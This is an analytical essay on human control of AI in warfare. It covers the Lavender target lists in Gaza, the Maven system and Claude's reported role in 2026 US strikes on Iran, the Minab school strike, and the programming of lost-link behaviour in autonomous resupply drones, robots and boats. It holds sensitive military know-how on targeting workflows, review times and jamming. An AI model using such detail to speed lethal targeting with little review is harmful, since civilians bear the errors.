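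According to a passage published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender made "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

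Checking that a target is male catches very few of Lavender's errors. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, and 10 of them, nine men and one woman, aren't fighters. The check removes the woman but leaves nine mistakes among the remaining 99 targets. An officer would have to look at the intelligence that led Lavender to mark a man to notice that he isn't a fighter.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain a 20-second check. Twenty officers working 12 hours a day could spend five minutes on each of 37,000 people in about 13 days, and the war was six months old when the report appeared. They could do much of this work in advance, because whether a man belongs to an armed group rarely depends on where he is on a given evening. But they can't check who else is in the house until he comes home. Other staff may have estimated the harm to civilians separately, in which case the 20 seconds would not include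 their work.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF told the Guardian Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF also told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives, and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. In the Washington Times (2024), the IDF more broadly denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It says analysts have orders to examine targets independently and verify that each strike would be acceptable under international law and the IDF's own restrictions.

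The two accounts are partly compatible. An army can order independent checks that its officers then skip, and a database meant only for cross-referencing becomes a target list if officers treat it as one. But the accounts can't both be right about whether the software itself marks people as suspected militants. Opinio Juris notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

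The six officers' first-hand accounts are valuable, but they can't show how common the 20-second review was. The Guardian's coverage doesn't independently confirm them, because +972 shared the accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that Israel used these tools more for speed than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. It is still unclear how the army arrived at its 10 per cent figure, how many of the 37,000 people it attacked, which ranks could approve a strike, and whether the short reviews continued after the early stages of the war.

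### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 31 March the Trump administration was claiming 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 a day that the technology allowed, according to the official who spoke to Manson.

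Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's chatbot Claude was one part of that system (Defense One, 2026). Accounts differ on how much the software produced on the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

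Military Times also reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a lawyer who reads the draft still has to check the facts behind it, because a language model given a wrong record can write a fluent justification for attacking the wrong building.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas in this war one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day without a day off, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar didn't specify which work he was counting. Five minutes may be plenty of time to assemble a file for other people to review, but it is very little time to check whether a building's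 use has changed since it was first listed.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed.

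The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

American records still classified the site as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

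*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe how such a site is normally reviewed. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison for Minab, or whether Central Command used *target vetting*, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target.

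The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg. The proposed target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout. These people had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack.

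Neither the number of reviewers nor the length of each review is public. Twenty imagery specialists working three 12-hour days would have about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and five would have just under 11 minutes.

Extra minutes of review might not have saved the school, because several reviewers who all consult the same wrong record may do no better than one. The reviewers at Minab needed evidence from outside that record, and it was easy to find. Recent satellite images showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

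Civilian-harm specialists might have looked for such things, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, nobody from the team reviewed the site. One specialist working three 12-hour days would have had about two minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

### Old data, human error or AI?

The Pentagon had not released its report on the strike by mid-October 2026, so the public explanation depended on anonymous officials and on evidence that outsiders could check, such as satellite images.

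Outdated data is the best-supported cause. Sources briefed on the inquiry described it to several news organisations, and the images confirm that the site had changed years earlier. Human error is hard to separate from outdated data, since people kept the records. An analyst's observation never reached the target database, reviewers missed what was visible from above, and officials left important databases unconnected for years. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By July, KEYT reported, an official was attributing the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

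The evidence against AI is weaker and concerns something narrower than the choice of target. Nobody has shown that software picked the school. It was a fixed site that American records had classified as military for years, so it probably reached the target list without AI. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. GZERO Media observed that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it in this strike. *AI at war in Iran* (The National, 2026) quoted an analyst who thought an AI error was possible but hard to prove, because outsiders didn't know what intelligence the system received or how it generated targets.

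Bloomberg's later reporting attributes part of the failure to the use of AI. Officials said that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says that others are responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. After the strike, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule the target out.

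Palantir's defence and the officials' criticism can both be true. If Maven was never designed to notice stale records, it worked as intended, and the staff were counting on a check that did not exist. Whether they had good reason to would then depend largely on what Palantir or the Pentagon had told them about the software, which isn't public.

Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make the error behind the strike, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That seems plausible for software built to make such checks, and some targeting experts now want targets checked automatically against services like Google Maps. But nobody has published a test of how many schools this would catch, or how many military sites it would wrongly rule out as targets.

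A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the Minab strike and one in Lamerd that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. Its report isn't binding, and a finding that an attack was indiscriminate doesn't show whether software helped choose the site. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still assessing from the available evidence whether the Minab strike broke the law of war, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

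The number of similar mistakes is also unknown. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". The command has only one civilian-harm specialist, so it will not open many investigations, however many mistakes there were. One official told The Intercept (2026) that hundreds of cases from Iran were waiting for that specialist, who hadn't finished with earlier strikes in Yemen.

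### Was approval a formality?

Critics argue that a person who approves targets at this speed does little more than sign off on them. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that the war has amplified long-standing concerns about AI-supported targeting. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials say that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these tools mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory.

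Defenders reply that the tools take over the searching and sorting, which leaves people more time to think. Cooper says AI helps his staff get through vast quantities of data quickly, while humans decide what to attack and when. The IDF calls its information systems "merely tools for analysts". On this view, a commander who approves a strike remains responsible for it, however the target was found.

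Both sides accept that the software saves time, so its effect depends largely on how armed forces use the time saved. Suppose a team used to spend nine hours collecting information about a target and one hour judging it, and software cuts the collecting to one hour. In the same ten hours, the team can now spend nine hours judging and approve one target, or spend one hour judging each target and approve five. Defenders describe the first choice and Feldstein describes the second, but an army can also choose something in between.

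The scale of the Iran campaign suggests that much of the saved time went into attacking more targets. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that staff at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The cuts were a political choice made before the war, not a result of using Maven, but they make it harder to believe that faster software led to more careful review of the risk to civilians.

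The defenders are right that commanders remain legally responsible, even for a target approved in 20 seconds. But Article 36 demanded accountability in the sense that somebody should answer for the outcome, and that hasn't visibly happened at Minab. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. In October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

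"Formality" is a fair description of the Lavender review if the source's account is accurate, because checking a target's sex can't establish whether he is a fighter. The word fits Minab less well, because several kinds of specialist reviewed that target and may have done so conscientiously. A slower process with the same database could have led to the same children's deaths, although more time would have given somebody a better chance to check other sources.

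### The records that could settle it

The American and Israeli militaries probably hold much of the evidence that would show which reading is more accurate, because targeting software can log when a reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they approved the target.

| Record | What would suggest a formality | What would suggest real judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review, and the files opened | Seconds per target, with the underlying intelligence unopened | Time that varies with difficulty, with images and reports opened |
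| Rejected nominations, with reasons | Reviewers approved nearly all the nominations that audits later found to be wrong | Reviewers rejected most of the wrong nominations |
| Sources that each reviewer used | Everyone relied on one record | Somebody consulted a recent, separate source |
| Delays and withdrawals | Doubtful targets went ahead on schedule | Reviewers could hold a target back, and sometimes did |

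For Gaza, the most useful documents would be the army's study behind the 10 per cent error rate and the logs from the first weeks, when the 20-second reviews reportedly took place. The logs would show whether the source described a common practice or one unit's habits. If they showed officers regularly opening the raw intelligence and rejecting names, the IDF's account would be much more credible.

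For Minab, investigators would need the target's file, any request for vetting or image comparison, and a copy of what Maven displayed to each reviewer. But Minab attracted attention because it went so badly wrong, and it can't be used to judge the quality of the other reviews. Judging those would require independent analysts to check a random sample of the 13,000 targets. If they checked 300 and found no wrongly classified site, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent, though even 1 per cent would mean 130 sites.

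The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. If so, the 30 days have not begun. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of other civilian-harm investigations. The Pentagon has scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to The Intercept.

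## Human control of autonomous resupply

*Autonomous resupply* means delivery by uncrewed ground, air or water vehicles that navigate largely by themselves. Many of the vehicles that armed forces describe this way are remote-controlled, so the amount of human control varies widely. Delivering supplies does not require anyone to decide whether to attack, but people still have to decide what a vehicle carries, which route it takes, who gets the supplies and what it should do if it loses contact with its operator. They make many of these decisions before it sets off.

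### From cargo helicopters to ground robots

The US Marine Corps tried uncrewed resupply in Afghanistan from December 2011 to 2014. Its K-MAX helicopters flew programmed routes with cargo slung underneath, while operators on the ground monitored them and could intervene. The helicopters moved about 4.5 million pounds (2,000 tonnes) of supplies. One crashed during a delivery in June 2013 without injuring anyone.

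On land, the US Army tried leader-follower trucks, in which soldiers drove the first truck in a convoy and driverless trucks followed it. The soldiers in front chose the route and saw most hazards first, but would also have been the first to reach a mine. The Army tested the trucks with transport units from about 2019, then moved on to newer self-driving systems.

The Marine Corps now has a much smaller cargo drone, the TRV-150. *Unmanned Logistics Systems*, a page from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, describes automated launch, flight between set points, and automated landing. The drone can carry 150 pounds (68 kilograms), has a range of nine miles and needs two Marines to operate it, the Marine Corps reported after a 2023 demonstration. The first six production systems reached a logistics battalion in Hawaii in October 2023, according to NAVAIR's *Tactical Resupply UAS ready for the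 fleet* (2023). The U.S. Navy's *Marines conduct cargo UAS shipboard testing* (2026) describes tests aboard an amphibious ship.

Ukraine has by far the most experience with ground robots. They completed 2,931 missions in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*, 2026). The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 19,969 in July (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions*, 2026). It reached 31,398 in October, and the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms (ArmyInform, *Machines Instead of People*, 2026).

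These totals count only successful missions. Units log each one and earn points they can use to buy equipment. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Ukraine began awarding points for supply runs in September 2025, so some of the growth late that year may reflect better record-keeping. Without a count of the robots that never arrived, nobody outside the armed forces can calculate a success rate.

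*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) quotes a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. At about $10,000 each, the price one Ukrainian crew gave, those losses would cost $600,000 to $1.5 million a month. In another case, Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive.

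The same study reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade increased its monthly robot deliveries from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. Moving 300 tons a month takes 1,000 to 1,500 runs with typical loads. At that rate, the brigade would need about seven months to move as much cargo as the K-MAX helicopters moved in Afghanistan.

The US Army wants uncrewed boats because it is short of crewed ones. Its fleet shrank from 134 vessels in 2018 to about 70 in 2024, when fewer than 40 per cent were fit for their missions, according to government auditors cited in Military Times' *US Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* (2026). Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands the Army's logistics force in the Pacific, wants 30 to 100 uncrewed boats, each able to carry eight to ten shipping containers. They would wait in ports from South Korea to Australia, and his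 headquarters in Hawaii would control them. He told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the Army would keep crewed vessels for operations that need the most manoeuvrability.

The Army's order of 1 October 2026 sets a deadline of September 2028, the end of fiscal year 2028, for fielding autonomous watercraft resupply, Military Times reports. Gardner hopes to test a first boat in the summer of 2027, which would leave little more than a year to learn from the trial and put boats into service. The Army also wants to add autonomous functions to crewed vessels, according to *How The U.S. Army's 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous* (Trevithick, 2026).

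### One delivery, from request to handover

A platoon in a tree line might ask for mortar bombs, drinking water and batteries when the nearest point a truck can safely reach is 12 kilometres away. A ground robot at that point could carry 250 kilograms, but two other platoons might want it the same night.

An officer decides which platoon is resupplied first. Ukrainian officers told Bidochko that robots have given junior officers more freedom in how they carry out a commander's plan, because an officer who sees all the units on one live map can coordinate them directly instead of waiting for superiors' approval.

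The crew then decides what to put on the robot. A hundred litres of water weigh 100 kilograms, which leaves 150 for bombs and batteries. Sending all the bombs in one run saves time, but the platoon gets none of them if the robot hits a mine. Carrying them all together also makes a stranded robot more dangerous to whoever finds it.

The next decision is the route. Planners mark minefields, friendly positions and villages as keep-out areas, and a self-steering vehicle can be programmed not to enter them. This works only while the map is accurate. If families fleeing the fighting move onto a farm track that was empty yesterday, the boundary around their old village doesn't protect them. Sometimes there are few routes to choose from. One Ukrainian crew had only two usable roads in its sector, and Russian drones patrolled both.

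After departure, the three kinds of vehicle need quite different things from their operators:

| | Ukrainian ground robot | Marine Corps cargo drone | US Army boat in a 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | The crew plans it and can change it on the way | The crew programs it before take-off | Soldiers planned several missions in advance |
| Steering | Usually a remote driver | Software, between set points | Software, with a person watching |
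| Arrival | The driver finds the position, and soldiers unload | Software lands the drone or drops the load at a set place | A local harbourmaster oversaw the unloading |

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) confirms that people still drive most ground robots remotely, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't affect the cable, but an explosion can cut it, and its length limits the robot's range. A report from CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a run of less than an hour in which one soldier drove and another navigated. Russian jamming often disabled satellite navigation, so they steered at night by trees, towers and roads visible in video from a small drone overhead.

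A resupply trip by robot can take hours. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a soldier whose unit used one robot for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, an average of almost five hours per sortie. If someone has to drive the whole way, each driver can handle only one robot, a fan-out of one. Bidochko says each additional drone generally needs another operator. She adds that most so-called autonomous systems follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

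A robot that drives itself off-road must repeatedly perceive the ground around it, plan a path and steer along it. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian military research vehicle that does this with its own sensors and a local map, without a predefined path or precise satellite positioning. The difficult part is judging what counts as an obstacle. If the software treats tall grass as solid, the robot may never cross the field, but if it treats grass as harmless, the robot may drive over a wounded soldier lying in it. Engineers make this trade-off when they tune the software, as they do when they set the threshold on a target detector, and a supervisor watching a map would see nothing wrong.

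Control can also pass between people along the way. *Redefining logistics* (Jones, 2025) describes an Army trial at Pearl Harbor in which operators in Rhode Island, over 5,000 miles away, controlled a boat carrying a loaded ground vehicle. Near the port, they transferred control to a harbourmaster, who oversaw the lowering of the ramp. An operator in Arizona then drove the ground vehicle the last stretch to a waiting Humvee, though the Army called the whole demonstration autonomous.

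Handing control of a boat to a local operator makes sense near a pier. Over a high-orbit satellite link, a picture can take about half a second to reach a distant operator and a command to come back, and a boat moving at ten knots travels two and a half metres in that time. But during each handover, both operators may briefly think the other is in charge. The outgoing operator therefore needs to keep control until the incoming operator confirms having it. Software can enforce this rule but can't verify that the new operator understands the situation.

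Finally, the soldiers who receive the supplies can still be in danger. In CEPA's account, the robot removed the risk for the people who used to carry the load, but soldiers still took a risk when they hurried out of a dugout to unload it. Someone also has to check that the supplies are reaching the right side. A driver with a drone overhead can look before the robot stops. A cargo drone that drops its load at a programmed point can't make this check for its crew, so a platoon that has moved must be able to tell the crew by radio.

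### Forecasting demand and sharing out stock

The Army also wants to send supplies before anyone asks for them. In 2024 the head of its logistics modernisation team, Rob Watts, described a tool that would tell planners to "start moving some ammo to island X today" because the trip takes ten days. The tool would base this advice partly on intelligence about the threat. Military Times' *Future soldier resupply could rely on AI-powered logistics, robo-boats* (2024) reports this as an aim. It also describes a 2022 demonstration in which soldiers collected sensor data from equipment, and logistics specialists used analytical tools to work out within seconds what support a battalion needed from its brigade. Jones calls sending supplies before the need becomes urgent a "push" strategy.

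A garrison with 30 days of ammunition at its normal rate of use has only ten days' worth if fighting triples that rate. The boat also takes ten days to arrive, so planners who wait for the fighting to start have no margin for a storm or a late report. They would therefore like to send the boat now, but whether they should depends on how likely the fighting is.

With one boat and two islands, the software's estimate of where the enemy will attack determines which island gets supplies. Suppose it puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent for one island and 10 per cent for the other, and recommends supplying the first. If the enemy attacks the second, the ammunition needed there is on its way to the first. The recommendation may still have been reasonable, but an officer can't judge it without seeing both percentages and where they came from, and a message that reads "send 40 tonnes to island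 X" includes neither.

A push system also removes the check that supply requests provide, because a request carries information from someone who is there. Forecasts based on past use can be wrong when circumstances change. If a platoon's radios are jammed, it stops reporting, and software that doesn't distinguish missing reports from low use will treat the platoon as needing nothing when its need may be greatest. Units that learn how the ranking works may also exaggerate their consumption, just as people have long padded requests to quartermasters.

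Someone also has to tell the software what a good result is. Suppose a ground robot carries 250 kilograms of water per trip. Before dawn, it can make either three trips to a nearby platoon, or one trip there and one to a platoon further away. The near platoon wants 750 kilograms and the far one wants 250. Software that maximises the weight delivered makes three trips to the near platoon and leaves the far one with nothing. If it is also given a rule that every platoon must get something, it makes one trip to each and delivers 500 kilograms in total instead of 750.

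Neither rule is always right, since the near platoon may be the one under attack. But whoever wrote the rule has in effect decided which platoon goes without supplies, possibly months earlier and without knowing either one. Ukraine's points raise a similar issue. If short runs earn as many points as long ones, units have a reason to prefer short runs, so the number of points awarded for each run matters as well as the total.

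An officer keeps more control if the software shows two or three plans and who would run short under each, though comparing them takes longer than approving a single plan. The comparison is probably unnecessary for routine food deliveries, but when there isn't enough ammunition or blood for everybody, a commander should knowingly choose between the plans.

### When the link fails

Remote driving depends on a connection that the enemy tries to break. *Lost-link behaviour* is what an uncrewed vehicle is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. Nobody can intervene then, so people have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do.

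In a hypothetical example, a drone is carrying mortar bombs to a platoon eight kilometres away. It uses two units of battery per kilometre when loaded and one when empty. The crew plans on 28 units: 16 for the flight out, 8 for the flight back and 4 in reserve. Six kilometres out, jamming cuts the link, with 16 units left in the battery.

The drone can fly the last two kilometres, drop its load and come home, or it can turn around with the load. Either option uses 12 units of battery and leaves its reserve of 4. It could first hover and wait for the link to come back, but the reserve would last only three minutes if the drone normally flies at 40 kilometres an hour and hovering uses battery as quickly as flying.

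One kilometre further on, the drone has 14 units left and would need all of them to carry the bombs back. Beyond that point, it can't return unless it drops the bombs first. A crew that planned for an empty flight back and programmed "return home" for the whole route may have set the drone up to crash without realising it.

| Choice | What it risks | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The enemy may have taken the position, or the platoon may have left it, and nobody can call off the delivery | The platoon urgently needs the bombs and has just confirmed where it is |
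| Return | The platoon goes without. The enemy may follow the drone to its crew, and friendly troops who aren't expecting it may shoot at it | The situation at the drop site is changing, and the battery allows a loaded return |
| Land where it is | Enemy soldiers or children may find the bombs | The ground below is empty and in friendly hands |
| Abandon it after it comes down | The enemy may capture the bombs, useful parts and a stored route that leads to the platoon | Recovering it would put people in too much danger |

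The manufacturer determines which responses a drone has available, the authority that clears it to fly can restrict them, and the crew picks one when it plans the flight. People usually decide afterwards whether to abandon a drone, but a commander can set a rule in advance, such as sending nobody to recover one within five kilometres of the front.

Using the same response to a lost link for the whole flight is usually a poor choice. In this example, the crew could program the drone to return if the link fails in the first six kilometres. If the link fails later, the drone would continue only if it picks up a short-range beacon that the platoon has switched on, so the platoon would be approving the delivery when the distant crew can't. If there is no beacon, the drone could divert to a landing site that the crew chose beforehand. This comes close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call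 tracking, because the drone's behaviour then depends on whether the platoon is there. However, an enemy who captures the beacon could switch it on.

Ground robots currently have fewer options. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that a robot without a control channel either stops or "enters an uncontrolled state". Stopping is safest for anyone in front of the robot, but may leave it on an open road in view of enemy drones. Developers are working on robots that can continue or return by themselves, which Bidochko lists among the current priorities.

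Keeping a control link to resupply robots has become harder as routes have lengthened. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through areas that enemy drones watch. Crews therefore switch between radio, cables, relay aircraft and the satellite internet service Starlink. Since mid-2026, Russia has used special systems to jam Starlink's frequencies.

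A navigator in CEPA's report recalled a casualty evacuation in which the robot's Starlink connection dropped about every five metres. The robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres. It got through, but he thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. That figure is a guess based on one difficult trip, but the trip explains why crews want a robot that can keep driving through a short interruption without waiting for them.

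Recovering a stranded robot can require a second robot. The same crew fitted one with a hook for towing others and used it to try to retrieve a machine that weighed nearly 270 kilograms with its load. NextGen Defense notes that such recoveries keep useful parts out of enemy hands.

A boat that stops at sea will drift. At one knot it covers 24 nautical miles in a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or another country's waters. Naval News' *Pentagon Eyes New USV for Indo-Pacific Contested Logistics* describes a Pentagon request for a container boat that can make a round trip of 1,600 nautical miles in seas that range from moderate to very rough. At ten knots, that trip takes almost a week, so a boat that can't manage safely without its operator for many hours would be of little use. Someone in Hawaii will have to decide beforehand how long a boat full of missiles should try to restore contact,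 and whether it should then keep going, turn back or wait at a chosen point.

### Which rules cover an unarmed vehicle?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so a driverless supply truck doesn't need the approval from top officials that some autonomous weapons do. A separate clause exempts systems that aren't weapon systems, which would normally include planning software. The directive also requires weapon designers to give operators clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't require these for supply trucks, where they would be just as useful.

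Other rules do apply, the most general being Military Standard 882E. The directive cites it for weapons, but the Pentagon uses it for equipment of all kinds. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is. Running over a pedestrian falls into the worst category of harm, so even a small chance of it counts as a serious risk. The engineers then try to remove the danger by changing the design, for example by lowering the truck's speed or adding an independent brake. An official must accept any risk that remains, and larger risks require a more senior official.

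The standard also takes into account how much control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can step in needs more rigorous analysis and testing than software that only advises a driver. This rule is sensible for a self-driving truck and in some ways more exact than a general demand for human judgment, but it applies only to accidents. If a platoon runs out of ammunition because the software correctly followed a bad rule for sharing it out, nothing has malfunctioned, and a safety engineer may have no reason to list the shortage as a hazard.

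Aircraft also need clearance to fly. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Exception to Policy (ETP) Waiver for Tactical Resupply Unmanned Aircraft System* (2024) says that the TRV-150 drone had an interim flight clearance and that units could treat it as if it belonged to a lighter class. Only named types of unit could fly it, and the permission didn't extend to any other model.

The notice removed the need for a specialist drone operator so that ordinary units could experiment. Marines still needed a set level of drone qualification and an approved course. Until that course existed, they could fly under a qualified member of a tactical air control party, the Marines who direct aircraft from the ground. Units that couldn't meet these conditions had to use a specialist or follow the stricter rules for larger drones. An unarmed cargo drone can therefore have quite detailed human oversight, but these rules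 cover safe flying and don't determine which platoon gets the cargo.

Ukraine's experience suggests why training rules are worthwhile. Soldiers said in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) that many units there are getting ground robots for the first time without knowing much about how to plan missions or choose models. A country fighting for survival may reasonably distribute robots before it writes the manual, but the US Army isn't under that pressure with its boats.

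The international collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". They were written for crews, and it is debatable whether cameras and microphones with a remote supervisor are enough. The U.S. Army's *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (2026) says the service is engaging with international regulators to shape policies that support its uncrewed vessels. The Army therefore has an interest in how those rules are written, as well as a duty to sail safely.

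The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also cover non-combat uses. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a resupply truck loses its communications link, it must recognise the problem and stop by itself, or someone nearby must be able to reach a switch. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and its data sources, which would help an officer reviewing a resupply message. But the principles don't specify who must approve a supply-ranking system or what tests it must pass.

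### How much oversight does a delivery need?

The best argument for light oversight is that if a robot doesn't make the trip, a person often has to make it on foot. CEPA's report describes a driver who died when a drone hit his armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty, and six more soldiers who were injured in later attempts to reach the same casualty. In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. This is a forecast for one kind of war, with fixed front lines and repeated routes, not a measured result. But if it is even partly right, waiting an extra hour for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

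Robots reduce this exposure only while their communications link works. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian forces who had lost access to Starlink had to drive their robots from handheld consoles close by and needed infantry to escort them. More autonomy would be safer for people in this respect, because the robots would need less human steering.

A supply vehicle doesn't decide to use force, so the reasons for having a person judge each attack don't apply to every turn it makes. DiNapoli leaves logistics out of his proposed standard. For a robot on an empty track near the front, a good route and a sensible lost-link setting are probably enough.

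Human supervision is more worthwhile on public roads and in busy waters than near the front, where there may be few civilians left. Gardner's proposed first test, for example, would carry supplies between Oahu and Hawaii's Big Island, where other people sail. A supervisor who can stop the vehicle is worth having there, and so is a remote driver at the pier. In peacetime, any delays from this supervision would do relatively little harm, because a late container seldom leads to deaths.

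The cargo can also affect how much human control resupply needs. *US Army’s fresh look at watercraft includes unmanned options* (Defense News, 2024) describes an uncrewed boat that the Marine Corps showed at an Army exercise that year. The boat carries two anti-ship missiles into water about four feet deep, and Marines pull them ashore to a missile battery. Losing it would be far worse than losing a boatload of rations, even though it can't fire the missiles and so would seem to count as unarmed. Someone more senior should therefore approve its lost-link settings.

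The video a resupply robot needs to drive may also show an enemy position, so a supply run could lead to a target nomination. RAND says the limited autonomy ground robots have tends to be for tasks such as highlighting enemy positions, and Bidochko reports that Ukraine's Delta system now plans and tracks ground-robot missions alongside those of aerial drones. The boats in the Army's trial had interfaces for additional sensors, which could also support harbour security. Whoever reviews a nomination from a supply run should know that the video came from a low, shaking camera on a robot built to find a path, because a detector trained on video from above may perform poorly on it.

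A resupply vehicle can also be armed later. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian TerMIT, the type of robot in CEPA's account, can take modules that lay up to 20 anti-tank mines in one run. *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Tencore, the TerMIT's maker, has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots. The company says that only "a very small number" are in combat roles, though their missions are increasing every month. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit.

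If the US Army put a gun on a supply robot, the directive's exclusion for unarmed platforms would no longer apply. The directive also excludes mines, so it is unclear how it would treat a cargo robot that lays them. It exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at objects such as incoming drones while an operator supervises. The Army could therefore give a supply boat an automatic gun to defend itself without senior review, though the gun would still need testing and a person able to stop it.

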